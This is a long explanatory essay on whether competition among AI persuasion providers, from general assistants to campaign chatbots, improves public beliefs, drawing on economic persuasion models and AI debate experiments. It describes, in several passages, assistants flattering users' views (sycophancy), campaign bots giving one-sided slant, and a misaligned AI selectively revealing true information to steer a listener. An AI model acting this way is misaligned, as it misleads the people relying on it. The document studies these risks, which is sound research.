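# Does competition among AI persuasion providers improve or degrade public epistemics?

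## The claim that truth wins, and how it can be tested

Many companies now offer AI systems that inform people and argue with them. A person unsure about a tax proposal can ask a general chatbot, and a political campaign can have its own chatbot text the same person to make its case. An *AI persuasion provider* is anyone who supplies AI-generated information or argument that can change beliefs. A long tradition in political and legal thought holds that competition favors the truth, so a public with many rival sources ends up better informed than one with few.

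*Public epistemics* refers to how accurate, well-calibrated and correctable a population's beliefs are. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) similarly discusses humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well, along with the health of the information environment.

### From Milton to the maturation claim

The tradition starts with a complaint about censorship. Parliament began licensing the English press in 1643, as Solomon recounts in *History Speaks*, and a year later John Milton asked it to reconsider in *The Areopagitica*: "who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter?" The claim has conditions, though people tend to quote it as if it always held. Truth must be "in the field", and the encounter must be free and open, which it is not for a reader who hears only one side. Milton also did not open the encounter to everybody,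 since he refused to tolerate "popery, and open superstition", as the study guide LitCharts points out.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a censor cannot rule out that the opinion being silenced is true, so "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) quotes another passage of Mill's that comes closer to a theory of competition. Mill thought that as long as the popular view is one-sided, it is useful for the unpopular view to have one-sided defenders too, because they are the most energetic.

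In 1919, the US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes brought the market into the argument with his dissent in *Abrams v. United States*, a case about political leaflets. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's article on the case, Holmes thought the leaflets "silly" and no real danger to the country. In the dissent, quoted on the National Constitution Center's page on the case, he wrote that "the best test of truth" is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Read strictly, this claim is weaker than Milton's, because the best available test can still be a poor one.

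American courts and regulators have often invoked the idea. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite counts of 126 Supreme Court opinions and 87 Federal Communications Commission policy documents that allude to it. They also quote a legal scholar who wrote in 1978 that its assumptions "are almost universally rejected". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers doubters two historical examples: the lie about Jews murdering Christians for their blood lasted for centuries, and fascism was defeated by armies rather than arguments. A defender of Milton can answer that medieval Europe hardly offered a free and open encounter. That is a fair reply, but it makes the claim depend heavily on its conditions, so the practical question is whether a given market meets them.

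The *maturation claim* is that a new persuasive medium may mislead at first but comes to favour truth once rivals appear, norms form and audiences learn what to distrust. This version is easier to test because it predicts that accuracy should rise as a medium ages and gains competitors. The claim fails if competitors arrive and accuracy stays flat or falls.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) comes close to applying the claim that truth wins to AI. It suggests that if persuasive AI tools defend a wide variety of positions, valid arguments may outcompete specious ones and people may gradually agree on a better understanding. The same passage gives equal weight to two worse possibilities: people might change their minds more often and for worse reasons, or they might grow so suspicious of clever arguments that they stop listening to new ones.

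### Two contests

"Competition in AI" covers two contests that work differently. In one, *assistant makers* compete for users, who are both the customers and the people whose beliefs are at stake. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer much the same questions, and a user who dislikes one assistant's answers can open another. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, observe that such systems curate the information people receive, often in place of a traditional search.

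In the other contest, *persuaders* compete for an audience. A persuader, which economists call a sender, wants its audience to reach a particular belief or choice. In the 2026 US midterm elections, for example, campaigns texted voters and had chatbots continue the conversation when somebody replied. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used these chatbots even though he told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). The bots work from campaign-approved material, can hold thousands of conversations in a day, record what voters care about and in some cases try to change their minds.

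*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes the scale of this texting in July. The vendor Convos had worked with 10 campaigns the year before and was aiming for more than 100, with about half of those signed up. Another vendor, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or roughly one for every hundred texts. These are the vendors' own figures, and they measure activity rather than changed minds. The vendors' customers are candidates, who want votes, rather than voters.

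Gentzkow and Shapiro's distinction between product and information markets helps to judge whether either of these contests amounts to Milton's encounter. Firms compete in the *product market* when customers treat them as substitutes. They compete in the *information market* when they cover the same events and at least some people learn the facts that both report. The *Boston Globe* and the *Los Angeles Times* barely compete for readers, but they compete for stories because a scoop in one soon reaches readers of the other.

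Assistant makers are rivals in the product market, but it is much less certain that they are rivals in the information market. Newspapers can read each other's errors and rebut them the next morning, whereas a chatbot gives its answer to one person and competitors usually never see it. Rivals usually don't see what campaign bots say either. Experts also told Javaid that Republicans were taking up AI faster than Democrats, so a voter may well hear from only one side's bot.

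### Bias from the supply side and from the demand side

Gentzkow and Shapiro distinguish two kinds of distortion in the news. *Supply-side bias* comes from what owners, governments or sponsors want people to believe, while *demand-side bias* comes from what audiences want to hear. Competition tends to reduce supply-side bias but can increase demand-side bias.

Their example of supply-side pressure is from April 2004, when CBS News had photographs of American soldiers abusing detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the anchor Dan Rather to ask CBS to hold them back, and CBS agreed. About three weeks after getting the photographs, CBS learned that the reporter Seymour Hersh had some of them too and would publish them in the *New Yorker*. CBS then ran the story, and Rather told viewers that other journalists' plans to publish were part of the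 reason. Suppression works only while everyone who has the story goes along, and each additional outlet makes that less likely. Economists have formally modeled this and the related case in which opposed persuaders expose each other's omissions.

This reasoning assumes, though, that audiences prefer truth to falsehood and silence. Suppose instead that listeners tune in to a partisan radio host because they enjoy hearing the other party mocked. A rival can point out everything the host leaves out, and the host will lose no listeners, since they weren't looking for balance. Extra competitors may even make matters worse by letting each audience switch to a source that never contradicts it. Gentzkow and Shapiro compare this to a trial in which half the jury hears only the prosecution and the other half only the defence.

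They do not conclude that demand-side bias always defeats competition. Some people choose like-minded sources because they sincerely believe those sources are more accurate. A source that relies on such people needs a reputation for accuracy, which a competitor can seriously damage by exposing a clear distortion. The effect of competition therefore depends heavily on why an audience likes agreement, and on whether the distortion is a checkable falsehood or subtle spin.

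AI provides examples of both biases. Deseret News (2026) describes Convos' chatbots as relying entirely on a candidate's website, past remarks or favourite talking points. This is supply-side *slant*, the selection of information that favours one side, and it doesn't require any false statements. An assistant that flatters its user's opinions, a tendency AI researchers call *sycophancy*, is an example of demand-side bias. Both biases can arise in either contest. Assistant makers also face supply-side pressure, from owners with opinions and governments with leverage over them. Campaigns also respond to demand, using what their bots record about each voter's wants to shape later messages.

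### Many firms, few sources

There is a purely statistical argument for having many voices, though Gentzkow and Shapiro caution that it proves little. A rational listener who receives many pieces of informative evidence will come to believe the truth, provided the pieces are statistically independent. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and hears reports that are each right 70 per cent of the time. One report in favour gives odds of 7 to 3, or 70 per cent. Three independent reports in favour give odds of (7/3)³, about 12.7 to 1, or 93 per cent. But if three newspapers all reprint one wire story, the listener has only one independent report and should stay at 70 per cent.

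The number of firms is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence there is. Ten assistants that draw on the same web pages might provide little more evidence than one. A monopolist could in principle consult a wide range of sources and summarise them honestly, which Gentzkow and Shapiro note is the job of reporters and editors. The case for competition has to rest on whether rivals give one another an incentive to collect, check and publish evidence.

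### What "better informed" can mean

Even with good data, people can disagree about whether competition helped because they are measuring different things. They might measure the accuracy of what providers supply or the accuracy of what people believe afterwards. They might also measure *calibration*, which is the match between confidence and accuracy. About 70 per cent of the claims a well-calibrated person holds with 70 per cent confidence are true. Another measure is *polarization*, or disagreement across a population, which can concern opinions, votes or dislike of the other side.

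An invented example shows how easily these can diverge. A town is voting on whether to replace its bridge, and ten factual statements bear on the choice. At first all the residents rely on the same local rumours, which are right about statements 1 to 6 and wrong about the other four. They believe each rumour with 60 per cent confidence, which matches the share that are right.

Two campaigns then launch chatbots, and each tells half the town only true things. The "yes" bot corrects its listeners on statements 7 and 8, about the bridge's condition, but they draw a false inference about the price and now get statement 6 wrong. The "no" bot corrects its listeners on statements 9 and 10, about cost, but they wrongly infer that the old bridge is sound and now get statement 5 wrong. Everyone now feels 95 per cent sure.

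| | Rumours only | After the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied statements that are true | 6 in 10 | All |
| Statements each resident gets right | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average confidence | 60% | 95% |
| Statements on which the two halves disagree | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The providers now say nothing false, and the town's beliefs are slightly more accurate. But its calibration is much worse, and its residents have gone from complete agreement to disagreement on most of the facts (opinion polarization). A persuasive liar with no competitors could instead get everyone to agree on something false. So neither agreement nor a high score on fact-checks of what providers say is, by itself, a sign of a healthy public.

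### Early worries about persuasive AI

People feared that AI would upset the contest between truth and falsehood even before ChatGPT was released. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) observed that a developer can train a system to persuade just by asking people afterwards whether they changed their minds, whereas training one to explain correctly requires experts to check the explanations. Barnes estimated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute practice conversations at $20 an hour. Developers can also create persuasive systems without intending to, because training on customers' ratings tends to produce systems that tell customers what they want to hear.

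Barnes's account of competition nearly reverses the maturation claim. Ideologies already compete, and their success depends partly on truth, partly on luck and partly on how aggressively believers spread them. Better persuasion technology makes converts more likely to stay and passes doctrines on with fewer errors, so truth matters less. People who fear manipulation by somebody else's AI then limit themselves and their children to content that matches their own ideology. In the extreme case, society splits into "completely isolated ideological clades" (branches of a family tree), and more rivals would then mean less contact between them.

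The post included scenarios for 2026, five years ahead. In the central one, assistants get their best ratings by giving strong arguments for the user's existing position and weak versions of the opposing one. In the optimistic one, assistants are obviously untrustworthy and researchers concentrate on getting the answers right. Barnes was not confident about any of this. She gave a 30 per cent chance that assistants which people trust more than their friends, on questions they cannot check, would be technically possible early enough to matter, and she called such figures "very made-up numbers". She also gave reasons for doubt, namely that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate and that political canvassing seems to achieve very little. The post's guesses about products have proved fairly accurate, since people now use assistants in place of search and campaigns run persuasive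 bots. The isolated camps are a guess about how audiences would respond, which is much harder to foresee.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training make it plausible that such AI will not be reliably truthful. The main harm it identifies is what epistemologists call *undercutting defeat*, in which someone learns something that removes their reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, someone who sees a wall that looks red, and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, loses their reason for thinking the wall is red, even though it may be.

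This could happen to arguments. Suppose a reader finds 80 per cent of arguments for true claims convincing and 40 per cent of arguments for false ones. Being convinced by an argument then doubles the odds that its claim is true, which should move an undecided reader from 50 to 67 per cent confidence in the claim. If AI writes the arguments and the figures rise to 98 and 95 per cent, true claims still have a slight advantage, but being convinced should move the same reader only to 51 per cent. The sensible response is to stop trusting arguments, including the good ones. Adding competitors does not obviously help, because an undecided reader would then find both sides convincing. It helps only if one side can show the reader something that the other cannot answer.

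The evidence is mixed on whether persuasive AI is also truthful. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is encouraged by experiments in which the most effective strategy was to give facts and evidence, while an expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain stresses that the techniques that most increase persuasion also reduce accuracy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) raises the possibility that truth's advantage will shrink as AI grows more persuasive. The provider's choices also matter. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), instructing the model to use accurate information sharply reduced its ability to spread conspiracy beliefs.

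Robin McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, thinks some of these fears are overblown, since research finds AI roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts. McKenna worries most that a few powerful actors will dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. If that is right, the danger is too little competition, whereas Barnes thinks competition itself causes much of the harm.

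## Why opposed persuaders can force the truth out

Economics has a precise version of McKenna's worry about a few dominant voices. A persuader without rivals can leave an audience no better off than if it had heard nothing, even when everything the persuader says is true and the audience understands exactly how the persuader operates. An opponent can change that completely, but only under certain conditions.

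### A prosecutor with no opponent

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the standard model, Bayesian persuasion, in 2011 with an example about a court. The judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. She wants correct verdicts, so she convicts anyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants convictions, guilty or not, and chooses which investigation to run, but must report all its findings truthfully.

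Without an investigation the judge acquits everybody, and a perfect investigation produces 30 convictions. The prosecutor does best with a deliberately imprecise investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. If the investigation incriminated even one more innocent person, the likelihood of guilt would drop below 50 per cent and she would convict nobody.

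The judge knows how the investigation works, and her beliefs are perfectly calibrated. But she gets only 70 of 100 verdicts right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies the model to a single misaligned AI. A listener has to guess the answers to several yes-or-no questions, and the AI wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are independent, she, like the judge, does no better than she would with prior knowledge alone. If they are correlated, the AI's best strategy can give her some useful information, but Yachbes and Tardos prove that her expected score cannot rise by more than half. In their six-question example, it rises by about 26 per cent.

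### Adding a defence lawyer

Now suppose a defence lawyer, who wants acquittals, can also commission investigations, and all results are public. Of the 60 incriminated defendants, 30 are guilty and 30 are innocent. The defence needs only a test that conclusively identifies one of the guilty. Each of the other 59 then has a 49 per cent chance of being guilty, so the judge acquits them all and convictions fall from 60 to 1. The prosecutor can respond with a test that clears one innocent person. Exactly half of the remaining 58 are guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict them all.

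Each of these moves takes somebody out of the doubtful group. The defence gains by splitting a mixed group if the judge would convict it, and the prosecutor gains if she would acquit it. The two sides run out of profitable moves only when every group is entirely guilty or entirely innocent. This is *full revelation*, in which the audience learns everything the persuaders could tell it about the question. The judge convicts the 30 guilty people and acquits the 70 innocent ones.

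This exchange shows that no halfway outcome can be an *equilibrium*, where neither side gains by changing course alone. It doesn't predict how a trial would run, because in the formal model both sides choose their investigations simultaneously. The prosecutor would prefer 60 convictions and the defence none, but neither can suppress what the other has published.

### When both sides already know the facts

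Paul Milgrom and John Roberts reached a similar conclusion in 1986 for persuaders who already have the evidence and can stay silent but cannot lie. As Gentzkow and Shapiro explain the result, the truth comes out as long as there is always at least one party who would prefer the audience to have accurate beliefs. For example, Democratic newspapers gain by printing evidence of Republican politicians' corruption when voters underestimate it, and Republican newspapers gain by printing evidence that clears their side when voters overestimate it.

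Gentzkow and Shapiro illustrate this with the nineteenth-century Crédit Mobilier scandal, in which mainly Republican congressmen took bribes for favourable votes. The nominally independent *New York Sun* broke the story. Democratic and independent papers gave it more space and reported more of the key facts than Republican papers, one of which called the accusation a "libel". Many people in large cities read several papers and could piece the story together. The result does not apply to people who read only one paper, and in the early weeks readers of Republican papers were much less likely to learn the important facts. The model also assumes that papers cannot flatly deny a true story, as Republican papers did here.

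Allowing lies does not necessarily ruin the result if the penalty for lying is high. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) studies two persuaders who incur a penalty when they misreport. Both tell the truth when the facts point clearly one way or the other, and the audience makes mistakes only in a middle range of close cases. For any given case on one side of the line, both persuaders become truthful if the penalty for one of them is high enough. The penalty is probably low for a chatbot whose conversations nobody else reads.

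Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole considered an employer who cannot see how hard investigators work and can base their pay only on the final decision. They found that hiring two advocates with opposed interests then either produces more information or costs less than hiring one unbiased investigator.

### What each persuader must be able to reveal

Competition works better in the courtroom example than it does in general. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which competition keeps the public ignorant. Two pharmaceutical firms each sell a drug that works well for one consumer in five. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more than 50 per cent likely to work for them. Each firm decides whether to reveal which consumers its drug works for. The table gives the share of consumers who buy from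 firm 1, followed by the share who buy from firm 2.

| | Firm 2 stays silent | Firm 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 stays silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Firm 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Both firms would sell more if both revealed, because the cautious half of consumers would start to buy. But each firm sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does. If only one firm reveals, four-fifths of consumers learn that its drug won't help them, and the less cautious half of those people buy from its rival. So the firms reveal nothing when they compete, though they would reveal everything if they colluded.

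The outcome reverses if each firm can also test the other's drug, because each would expose its competitor's failures. More generally, competition can never reveal less than collusion, whatever the persuaders want, if each persuader acting alone can replace any outcome with any more informative one that the group could produce. Gentzkow and Kamenica call such a setting *Blackwell-connected*, after the statistician David Blackwell. If colluding persuaders would tell the public more than competing ones do, at least one of them must prefer the more informative outcome. That persuader could bring it about alone, so the less informative outcome was not an equilibrium. Without the condition, there are always some preferences for which collusion informs the public better. If the condition holds, all the persuaders have access to the same evidence, and their interests are strictly opposed, then the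 only equilibria are the most informative outcomes available.

Whether political campaigns meet the condition depends on who has the evidence. Voting records are public, so either side's chatbot can bring them up. A candidate's private dealings or internal polling may be available to only one side, and then the campaigns are in the same position as the drug firms.

Competition can also reduce what people learn when each party can supply only part of the evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine one food company that uses genetically modified ingredients and another that does not. The first wants consumers to be certain about safety, and the second benefits from their doubts. If either company could settle the question alone, the first would do so. But when each can supply only part of the evidence, the second supplies none, so consumers stay uncertain and learn less than they would have from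 a merged company.

### Silence, noise and small budgets

Even where the condition holds, the result depends on how the persuaders compete. The economists Fei Li and Peter Norman have analysed one exception, which concerns timing. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that when persuaders take turns, each may withhold something it would like the audience to know because it expects disclosure to provoke further disclosures. Suppose a mayor would like voters to know that crime fell, but knows that a rival would reply with the cost of the policing. If the mayor would rather voters heard neither fact than both, the mayor says nothing. The rival then has no reason to bring up the cost, so voters learn neither fact even though both sides could speak at any time.

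An extra persuader can also reduce the amount of information. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, persuaders choose how many independent studies to publish. The first persuader would most like none and the second would most like one, but both have two as their next choice. With only these two persuaders, no equilibrium has two studies or fewer, because at zero the second adds one, at one the first adds one, and at two somebody wants to withdraw a study. If a third persuader who doesn't care about the outcome publishes two studies, the others can't withdraw them and don't want to add more. The public ends up with two studies when it would otherwise have had at least three. When all persuaders have access to the same studies, an extra persuader cannot make the least informative equilibrium less informative.

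Randomness is another problem, because a persuader who can't predict what the others will reveal can't tell how much to add. Expensive evidence is also a problem, because persuaders who would all like the public to know something may each wait for somebody else to pay for it.

The model's assumption that fits AI worst is that no persuader can drown out another. In the model, the audience reads everything without effort, so the judge reads any test the defence lawyer presents, and the most harmful thing a persuader can do is say nothing. AI can easily produce thousands of irrelevant or repetitive messages, and a voter with ten minutes to spare may never reach the one that matters.

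*Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026) examines persuasion when the budget for sending reports is limited. When one persuader controls the whole budget, the audience gets only what it would have had by default. Dividing the same budget between two opposed persuaders can make the audience better off, but only in some equilibria. At one critical budget, there is one equilibrium with silence and another with informative reports. Both persuaders do equally well in either, so they have no reason to choose the one that helps the audience. Recent work with other set-ups has not restored a general rule either. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026), in which each persuader sees a different part of the truth, describes the earlier literature as showing that the effect of competition depends on the information environment.

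### Rival AIs, none of them on the user's side

A prosecutor and a defence lawyer want exactly opposite things, whereas AI providers' aims usually overlap. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, first posted in 2025, extend the theory to providers like these. A user has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts that the AIs know more about. Each AI has its own interests in what she does. No single AI needs to share her interests, but some weighted combination of the AIs' interests must come close to them. In symbols, there are weights w that are not negative and add up to one, and a constant c, such that for every action a and every state of the world y

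|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

where U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' payoffs, u is the user's payoff, and ε is the largest error.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. The numbers here are invented. A patient needs one of three drugs, each from a different company with its own model. Each model values a prescription at the benefit to the patient, between 0 and 0.7, plus a bonus of 0.3 if the drug is its sponsor's. No model can be trusted alone, but the average of the three gives every drug the same bonus of 0.1. It therefore ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would, so ε is zero. If one company has no model, the average of the other two gives their sponsors' drugs a bonus of 0.15 each and the third drug none. The best choice of c then leaves an error of 0.075.

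The doctor never has to calculate this average, which matters because of what it implies about the providers' incentives. If any provider switched to a completely helpful model, the doctor would learn her best action and take it. In equilibrium no provider wants to switch, so each one likes the current outcome at least as much as the one in which she decides perfectly. The current outcome therefore also scores at least as high on the weighted average of their interests. Since that average is within ε of her own interests, the current outcome can be at most 2ε worse for her than perfect advice. With all three companies present she loses nothing, and with one missing she loses at most 0.15.

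Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result:

- **A user who consults every AI and uses them optimally** does within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her, provided such an AI could teach her the best action.
- **A less sophisticated user** honestly reports her beliefs and tends to pick better options without always picking the best. She also does nearly as well as possible, if what she knows and what the AIs know largely overlap and the conversations are long enough.
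- **A user who tests all the AIs and then uses only the best one** does within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her, even if no AI could teach her everything relevant.

The bound for the less sophisticated user is very loose. With four options and a 5 per cent chance that the conversation fails, it takes about 240 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee that her estimates are within 0.1. Real conversations may converge far sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will. The version in which she picks one AI is more useful, and it resembles how people choose an assistant.

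All three results concern decisions rather than beliefs. A judge who would convict either way may never learn whether the weapon was a knife or a gun. Collina and colleagues note that Dilip Ravindran and Zhihan Cui's earlier proof of full revelation can apply only if every state of the world calls for a different action. A public could therefore make good decisions and still have gaps in its beliefs.

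The providers must also take account of one another. Collina and colleagues return to the courtroom example, now with two-thirds of defendants guilty and a judge who scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer each plan as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence designs an investigation that clears all the innocent and half the guilty. The judge then averages 5/3, when she would score 2 if every verdict were correct. She would also average 5/3 by convicting everybody, so hearing from two biased sources gains her nothing, even though their interests add up exactly to hers. This kind of isolated planning is a real concern with chatbots, because they talk to people in private.

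Collina and colleagues also tested whether suitable weights exist. They had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated the ratings as the user's interests. A hundred rewordings of the same instructions stood in for the misaligned providers. The best weighted combination had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single provider. When they used people's average film ratings as the user's interests, the reduction was about 75 per cent. A simple average did worse than the best single provider on films, so the weights matter. The moral test was favourable because the providers used paraphrases of the user's instructions. Both tests also measured average error, while the theorem depends on the worst case.

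Separate simulations tested the equilibria in small invented markets and in one market based on film ratings, with up to six providers. Each provider began with the advice it would give as a monopolist. The providers then took turns making offers that were better for both themselves and the user, until none could make another such offer. Users always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often better. In most cases, adding a second provider helped them a lot. These results are encouraging for markets with few firms, but the simulated users could calculate exactly what each provider's advice was worth.

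### One model for everybody

Real assistants serve millions of people who want different things. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) show that the guarantee still holds with many users if providers can give each user a different model. This requires that each provider's interests can be separated user by user, and that each user's interests are close to a weighted combination of the parts of the providers' interests that concern her. If a user were getting poor advice, some provider could then gain by improving its offer to her without changing what it tells anyone else. The guarantee covers only information that the relevant providers have in common.

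If each provider must offer all users the same model, the market can fail completely under the same condition. Suppose Ann and Ben can each pick one of 20 options, which is worth 1 if they pick the right one, or give up, which is worth 0.1. A blind guess is worth 0.05 on average, so without help they give up. One provider gains 0.25 if Ann succeeds and 0.75 if Ben gives up. The other gains 0.25 if Ben succeeds and 0.75 if Ann gives up. With personalized models, the first provider helps Ann, the second helps Ben, and both users get 1. When each provider has to offer both users the same model, a provider that helps one also helps the other and loses more than it gains, so both providers say nothing and both users get 0.1.

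A single model can still work under the stronger condition that each provider's interests are close to a weighted combination of its users' interests, along with some further assumptions about what a conversation can convey. But Collina and colleagues show that this guarantee is fragile, because one new user whom a provider wants to keep uninformed can make it stop informing the existing users too. With personalized models, the existing users keep their guarantee.

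This is a surprising point in favour of personalization, which people usually associate with manipulation. It applies to assistant makers because their users can compare offers and leave. A voter who gets a personalized text from a campaign's chatbot has not chosen it from competing chatbots, so the theorem does not cover that case.

Collina and colleagues checked the conditions with American survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Combinations of models matched a group's answers better than any single model did, and adding models improved the match. Some groups were consistently harder to match, and among political groups the hardest was "very conservative". Errors were roughly 30 to 40 per cent larger for the stronger condition. The test counts a group as well served when a model favours the answers the group already gives, so it measures how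 well opinions are represented and cannot show whether anyone would become better informed.

### What users have to know and want

The theorems assume that users know how each AI behaves. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption because a released model has fixed weights and people learn from experience how it answers. That is fairly reasonable for a popular assistant, although its maker can replace or adjust it, but much less reasonable for a campaign bot that a voter hears from once. Collina and colleagues also accept that the assumption of fixed behaviour will fit AI less well as agents begin to change over time.

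Users must also be able to judge how good the advice is. A doctor can see which patients recover, but someone who asks an assistant about a tax proposal may never find out whether the answer was right. Barnes worried about questions of this kind. Users also have to draw correct conclusions from biased evidence. The judge in the first example knew that the investigation incriminated 3 in 7 innocent people. If she had treated every incriminating result as proof, the prosecutor would have incriminated all 100 defendants and won every case. Experiments can test whether real people can draw correct conclusions from two arguing AIs. The providers' task is also hard, because computing an equilibrium is intractable in general, even in simpler games of this kind.

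The theorems also assume that the user wants to decide well, since her payoff in the formal model depends only on her action and the facts. If she also enjoys hearing that she was right, an AI "perfectly aligned" with her would flatter her, so the theorems offer no protection against demand-side bias.

### When every provider leans the same way

The last assumption is that the providers' biases offset one another. Suppose a second prosecutor replaces the defence lawyer. If both prosecutors settle on the investigation that convicts 60 people, neither gains by revealing more, and the judge is again right 70 times out of 100. The same can happen with ten prosecutors.

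The formula gives the same answer. Suppose every drug company profits when doctors prescribe any drug, so each company's model adds 0.3 to the value of any drug and nothing to the value of rest. Since the weights add up to one, every weighted average of the models has the same bias. The smallest possible error is 0.15, and the guarantee allows a loss of twice that, or 0.3, which is the entire bias. Adding twenty more companies with the same interest would not improve the guarantee, but adding a provider that profits from rest could.

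Unintended errors can average out if they are independent. Collina and colleagues prove that if every developer tries to serve the user but misses in a random direction, the average of enough of their models comes close to her interests. Under their formula, a 95 per cent chance of keeping the error within 0.1 requires nearly 500 independent providers when there are four possible actions and 100 possible states of the world. Well-chosen weights might reduce that number, but adding providers would not remove errors that all the developers share.

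A provider might still give better advice than rivals with the same bias, for reasons that Collina and colleagues' model leaves out. Providers in that model care only about what the user does and earn nothing from being chosen, but real assistant makers earn money from their users, so one of them could gain by offering better advice. In a model by Ronen Gradwohl and colleagues, where the audience picks a single persuader, competition can force persuaders to be fully informative if they are unsure of one another's aims and any of them might share the audience's interests. Both effects depend on users being able to recognize the better adviser.

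## What people believe after hearing both sides from AI

The theorems assume that listeners can tell how good an argument is. To test whether real people can, researchers have used a *debate*, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers to a factual question and a judge then picks an answer. For comparison, other judges hear a *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for whichever answer the researchers assign it. Researchers usually run these experiments to learn whether people could supervise AIs that know more than they do, but a debate is also the closest laboratory equivalent to two rival persuaders with one audience.

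### Arguments about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half accepted mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. Participants judged whether specific claims were true. A sound general view was not always enough to judge a claim correctly. For example, someone who firmly believes in masks may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

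Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of arguments with a chance to ask questions, and then answered again. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o played all the advisers and had scientific sources to cite. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and a session took about 11 minutes.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

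Most of that advantage came from judges being talked out of correct answers less often. Among judges with mainstream views, this happened in 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6 per cent of debates. Debate was not clearly better at correcting people who started out wrong. Of those who were wrong and very confident, 33 per cent changed their minds after a debate and 42 per cent after hearing one adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

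Debates made both mainstream and sceptical judges about 7 points more accurate. Debate beat the single adviser by 15.2 points among mainstream judges but by only 4.7 points among sceptical ones, and the smaller difference is not statistically significant. Debate's advantage was larger among mainstream judges because the single adviser made them 7.5 points less accurate, while it made sceptical judges 5 points more accurate. Rahman and colleagues also tested whether debate's advantage differed between the groups and found no statistically significant difference.

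Judges were overconfident in both set-ups, though less so after debates. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome (1 if they were right, 0 if they were wrong). Lower is better, and always claiming 50 per cent confidence scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, so with one adviser they would have scored better by claiming 50 per cent confidence every time.

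### A stronger debater and less familiar questions

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One pair concerned whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. By design, roughly half the participants held a mistaken general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each participant judged just one debate or consultancy, so unlike Rahman's judges, they couldn't apply lessons from one to the next.

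The study had 507 human judges across five conditions. In the main debate condition, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant increase. With one adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. The percentages imply that the debate condition had 92 judges and that they began well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A debate that merely confused them into guessing would therefore have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points. They ended with 53 right answers out of 92, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Better evidence comes from two other conditions, where people read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Accuracy there rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent. Neither rise is significant on its own, but accuracy rose in all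 three conditions, by an average of about 10 points, which is not far from Rahman's 7.

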